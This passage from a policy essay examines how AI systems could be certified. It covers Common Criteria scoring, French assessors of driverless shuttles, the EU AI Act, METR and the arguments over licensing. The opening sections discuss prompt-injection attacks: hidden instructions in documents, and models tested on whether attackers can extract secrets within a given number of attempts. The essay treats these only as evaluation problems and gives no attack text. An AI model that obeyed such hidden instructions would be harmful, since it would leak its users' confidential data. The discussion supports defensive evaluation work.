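At 11 points, the assistant could pass at EAL3 but not at EAL4. At 1 point, it would fail at every level from EAL2 upwards. If the AI system were available to only a few organisations, the laboratory might count it as specialised equipment, but that would raise the total only to 5.

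Evaluators can still calculate the scores, but the scores become less informative. If AI makes most attacks through ordinary conversation easy, nearly all of them will score close to zero, and evaluators will no longer be able to use the table to tell a weak defence from a better one. Scores would remain useful for attacks that need confidential documents or physical access, such as opening a smart card.

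Easy access to expertise also threatens the first claim, since attackers can use an AI system to search the access program for bugs. But the developer can fix a bug in that program, or prove that the program follows its rule, whereas training the model to resist one hidden instruction doesn't guarantee that it will resist another.

The ISO/IEC 25959 proposal also states that the general table needs changes to fit deep learning. It suggests rating attacks by computing time, the number of queries to the model and how much the attacker knows about the model. The project concerns images, but counting queries would also suit language models, because it would distinguish a defence that lasted 390 attempts from one that lasted 2,770.

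Those counts apply only to the attacker that Deep and colleagues used. They also tested three commercial models with only their standard safeguards. Two revealed all three secrets within 100 attempts, and the third took up to 3,000. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so the slower result could mean a better defender or a worse attacker. A certificate would have to name the attacking system, and the laboratory would have to repeat the test as better attackers appeared. Brown advises MindSpore's customers to decide how soon they need a re-assessment. For a language-model assistant, the usual five-year limit on certificates would be far too long.

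### Narrow claims and broad headlines

Critics can object that buyers will read such a certificate's narrow claim as a general one. This has already happened, or nearly happened, with AI. In March 2025 the Swedish security company Clavister (2025) announced an EAL4+ certificate for its "latest AI-powered software", a firewall. In June it clarified that the Security Target did not include the AI functions. MindSpore's first certificate was announced under the headline "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework", although its claims did not include trustworthiness in general.

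*Mind the Gap*, by Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, points out that evaluation assurance levels (EALs) measure how rigorously somebody checked the claims, though people commonly take them as a measure of security. An assistant certified at EAL4 for only the first claim would therefore sound safer than one certified at EAL2 for both.

Defenders can reply that the claims are public. Anyone could compare Clavister's announcement with its Security Target, but a developer that only calls its assistant "secure" gives buyers nothing to check that claim against. Certifiers also print warnings. For example, the French agency ANSSI states in its reports that certification is not a recommendation and doesn't guarantee that a product is free of exploitable weaknesses.

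This reply is convincing when the buyer is a bank with its own security department, but less so when it is a small firm that sees only the word "certified". Patel observes that buyers treat a certificate as a yes or no and rarely open the documents behind it.

A Protection Profile would help more than another warning. If it required exact conformance and included a claim about hidden instructions, developers could not leave that claim out. The profile would have to state the claim as a measured rate against a specified attacker, since no laboratory could confirm that a product never follows hidden instructions. Patel suggests that certificates could also include more detail in machine-readable form, such as how thorough the search for weaknesses was, but leaves open whether purchasing departments would read it.

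## Who could certify AI components under the law of 2026

Certifying a product requires someone with the authority to issue the certificate and a standard to judge the product against. The law already specifies who assesses driverless vehicles on French roads. For most other AI components in Europe, the legal duties don't begin until 2027 or 2028, largely because the standards and the assessors aren't ready.

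### Driverless shuttles in France

France regulates automated road transport much as it regulates metros, and the STRMTG approves the assessors for both. Automated road transport includes driverless shuttles and delivery vehicles that run on set routes or in set zones. Road assessors give an opinion on three files before a service opens, according to the second version of the STRMTG's guide to their work, *Mission de l'organisme qualifié agréé pour l'évaluation de la sécurité* (2025).

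| File | Who is responsible for it | What the assessor judges |
|---|---|---|
| Technical design file | The designer of the vehicles and equipment | Safety on a general type of route |
| Preliminary safety file | The organiser of the service | Safety on the actual route, and the test programme |
| Safety file | The organiser of the service | The finished system, the test results and the operating rules |

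Before any test in which the vehicles drive themselves, the assessor must agree that the organiser has controlled the risks to other road users. The guide also expects the assessor to visit the site during the tests and before opening.

The organiser then decides whether to open the shuttle service, but can open it only if the assessors give favourable opinions. For a metro line, the prefect makes this decision. A private assessor's refusal therefore matters more for a shuttle than for a metro line.

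STRMTG insists that assessors examine the system itself as well as how the developer produced it. The guide distinguishes their work from certifying equipment or suppliers, but it is still certification in the sense used here.

The assessors must be independent of the designer, the operator and the organiser, and a rule similar to the five-year rule for metro assessors applies to them. However, one company may work on the same project as both the approved assessor and the "independent safety assessor" described in the railway standards, provided that it uses separate teams. The company then earns two fees from the project, even if the teams are independent of each other.

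### A guide that doesn't mention AI

The STRMTG approves assessors in seven technical fields:

- faults in on-board systems
- faults in connectivity and positioning equipment
- cybersecurity
- roads and road equipment
- the vehicles' driving behaviour
- safety management in operation
- the overall safety of the system

The guide doesn't mention AI or machine learning, although driverless vehicles commonly use trained networks to detect people. The field of on-board systems covers hardware failures and software errors, but not systems that work as built and still aren't good enough. A camera that misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning would therefore come under the field of driving behaviour.

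In that field, the assessor judges whether the developer's driving scenarios cover the situations the vehicle can reasonably be expected to meet, and whether the vehicle responds to them safely. The guide doesn't set a maximum miss rate, a number of test images or rules for checking training data. This allows new methods, but two assessors could demand quite different evidence for the same detector.

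Assessors may also see little of how the developer trained the AI component. Vehicle development falls under type approval, the separate procedure that allows a model of vehicle on the road. Assessors take the results of type approval into account but do not re-examine them.

### The yearly audit

Once a shuttle service is open, its operator must commission an outside audit every year. The auditor reads documents, visits the site, reviews accidents and incidents, and gives an opinion on whether the service should continue. An auditor who finds a serious danger must tell the prefect immediately. The prefect can also order a fuller diagnosis of the system, or have an assessor review the operator's report on an accident.

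*Exigences applicables aux systèmes de gestion de la sécurité en exploitation* (Sovignet, 2026), another STRMTG guide, sets out the audit criteria. They concern the operator's organisation, including its staff's skills and how it handles emergencies and manages changes. The auditor needs approval only in safety management, not in driving behaviour. The auditor can therefore establish each year whether the operator records near misses and acts on them, but may not be qualified to judge whether the network still detects pedestrians well enough.

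A retrained network should get a closer examination because, as on the metro, a substantial modification needs new opinions before it enters service.

In March 2026, the STRMTG listed six approved bodies for automated road transport, including CERTIFER and Bureau Veritas, which also assess metros. Together they had 22 people authorised to take responsibility for assessments, most of whom covered only one or two fields.

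### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, reserves its strictest product rules for "high-risk" AI systems. A component built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product must undergo an outside assessment under one of the product laws listed in the Act.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component changed in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the new wording, under which a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A camera system that detects people on the track qualifies. An AI driver whose purpose is punctuality probably doesn't, as long as a certified train protection system keeps its failures from endangering anyone. Keeping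 the AI outside the certified part can therefore keep it out of the high-risk category.

The Act's effect depends heavily on the product:

| AI system | Effect of the high-risk rules |
|---|---|
| Safety component of a lift, ski lift or medical device | The Act's requirements apply directly and become part of the product's assessment |
| Safety component of a mainline train, aircraft, car or industrial machine | The requirements have to come through the sector's own rules |
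| Safety component of a metro | Apparently none, because EU rail law excludes metros |
| Biometric identification | Outside assessment, or self-assessment if the provider follows harmonised standards |
| Recruitment, credit scoring or road traffic control | Self-assessment |

The STRMTG supervises both ski lifts and metros, but an AI safety component on a ski lift would have to meet the Act's requirements, while the same component on metro line 14 would be subject only to French law.

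For a mainline train, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rail rules. This duty has applied since July, but the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls for such sector rules only "in due course". The same law moved industrial machinery into the same group as trains, but set a deadline of 2 August 2028 for the new machinery requirements to apply.

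### Notified bodies and self-assessment

When the Act requires an outside assessment, a notified body usually carries it out. A notified body is a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has designated for the work and reported to the Commission.

Many high-risk AI systems don't have to be checked by an outside body. For seven of the eight groups of uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including education, employment and law enforcement, the Act prescribes "internal control" (according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The provider checks its own system and declares that it complies. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary this is a first-party check, so it isn't certification in either the strict or the looser sense.

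For products such as lifts, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the law covering that product. Some of these laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such AI. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

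Notified bodies that already assess such products may temporarily assess the AI in them too, if authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, 18 months after the amendment's entry into force.

The amendment also introduces codes for what each body may assess. One set identifies the product law and another identifies the technology, such as AI that processes images or text. A body that assesses AI in lifts could therefore be designated for image processing but not for language models. The French list for road transport is not divided by technology. "Agentic AI" comes under the code for emerging technologies, even though there is no agreed method for assessing an agent that chooses its own steps.

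### Retraining under the AI Act

The AI Act is more lenient about planned changes than French transport law. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to VDE, changes that the provider has determined and documented in advance are exempt.

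The exception resembles the change plans that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical devices. The notified body would have to judge the plan carefully, because it might not see the later versions before they enter service.

Under a transitional exemption, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This protects firms that have already invested in a product, but also gives them a reason to postpone improvements. The law does not settle whether retraining with the same network structure counts as a significant change.

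### Postponed duties and missing standards

The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The official text confirms the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

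The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. They also asked for further standards that would let a manufacturer comply with both the AI Act and the law covering its product. These will build on the general AI standards, so they are unlikely to be finished first.

The delay matters because the Act's requirements are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. A standard could turn this into a procedure for choosing a figure and measuring accuracy against it. Setting the figure itself would be harder for a single standard, since a suitable miss rate for a lift door would be far too high for a train. Without a standard that does either, a notified body has to make its own judgement, as the French assessors do.

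### What an EUCC certificate would add

An EUCC certificate could help a provider show that a high-risk system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements. Under article 42, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet those requirements as far as the certificate covers them, provided the Commission has published a reference to the scheme for this purpose.

A certificate might give only limited help. One that covered only the office assistant's claim about unauthorised users would not cover instructions hidden in documents. The Act's cybersecurity requirements also cover attacks on training data and inputs designed to make a model err, so a certificate that left these out would support only part of the case for compliance.

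The amendment makes a second route more visible. High-risk systems that meet the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Neither route covers accuracy, training data quality or human oversight, which matter most for a person detector.

### Evaluators of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, on which companies build many products. The Commission supervises the models' developers, who can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but no notified body certifies the models.

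The Commission's AI Office has a role in certifying some systems that a company builds on its own model. When such a system is high-risk and needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly but doesn't choose it, which weakens the conflict of interest found in metro and Common Criteria assessments. This arrangement will rarely apply, and mainly to biometric systems, because the AI Office has no such role for AI in regulated products and most of the other listed uses need only self-assessment.

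Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The timing is closer to the yearly audit of a French shuttle operator than to the approval required before opening. A developer may release several models between audits.

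Other outside evaluation depends on agreements with developers. METR, an American non-profit, tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and whether this could make them dangerous. The table compares METR with the two kinds of assessor that have a legal role.

| | Common Criteria laboratory | French shuttle assessor | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer must supply the evidence that the assurance level requires | The assessor must have the information it considers necessary | Whatever the developer agrees to give |
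| Pay | From the developer or another sponsor | From the client | No fee from the developer for an evaluation |
| Power to refuse | The certification body can refuse a certificate | An unfavourable opinion prevents opening | None |
| Common standard | Common Criteria | French law and STRMTG guides, with nothing specific to AI | Its own methods |

METR is financially more independent than the laboratories, but its access to models is less certain, since a developer can withhold its next one. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, and said its other reports hadn't needed such approval. Some review was reasonable because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, but a reader can't tell whether the review affected the conclusions.

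The lack of a common standard is harder to fix than the lack of access. A law can compel a developer to open its records, but auditors would still need to know which findings should lead them to refuse certification. If an auditor only checks whether a developer has followed its own safety policy, the developer has in effect written its own Security Target without a Protection Profile, and a weak policy would be easier to comply with than a strict one.

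### The case for licensing

Licensing would give a regulator the power to refuse permission. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. He also called for safety standards and audits by independent experts. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI companies, considered both licensing and giving a supervisor enforcement powers as ways to enforce standards for the most capable models.

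The transport authority has to show that a metro is safe before passengers travel on it. With an audit alone, the developer can release the product first, and the auditor then has to find evidence against it. This difference matters most when the first serious failure could kill people.

The French system also answers the objection that officials don't understand the technology, since the prefect relies on approved assessors.

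### The case against it

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) questions whether proposals for licensing and auditing AI are technically and institutionally feasible. The EU's experience since then gives some support to these doubts. Although it had a law, a timetable and a long tradition of notified bodies, the EU had to postpone the high-risk duties because standards and authorities weren't ready.

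The supply of assessors is a related problem. In France, 22 people can take responsibility for assessing automated road transport. A general licence for AI would need many more, and the people who best understand the newest models often work for the companies that build them. Villé described the same difficulty with metro specialists in 1998.

Goodman and Trehu (2022) argue in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that a poorly defined audit can give false assurance by making a system look trustworthy without examining what matters. At La Milesse, CERTIFER accepted a faulty process even though the standard was clear. An assessor of a trained network has no such standard, so false assurance would be easier to give and harder to discover.

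Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks*, object that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so that a flaw in one widely used model could affect many products at once. The European Parliament and Council share the concern about small firms but don't oppose outside assessment. Their amendment gives these firms a simpler documentation form and lets them simplify parts of their quality management.

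Altman later took the other side, telling a Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI. His change of mind is a reason to judge his earlier argument separately from the interests of the companies that make it, though it doesn't refute the argument.

The objections about cost and staffing are the weakest. A licence could apply only above a threshold, as Altman first proposed, and France built up its metro assessors over two decades, from almost none to 14 approved companies. The lack of a standard is a more serious objection, though how serious depends on what the licence covers. A shuttle has a known route, an operator and human drivers to compare it with, so an assessor can at least state what would justify a refusal. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and until regulators agree on which results would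 count as a failure, a licence for one would mostly show that an assessment had taken place.
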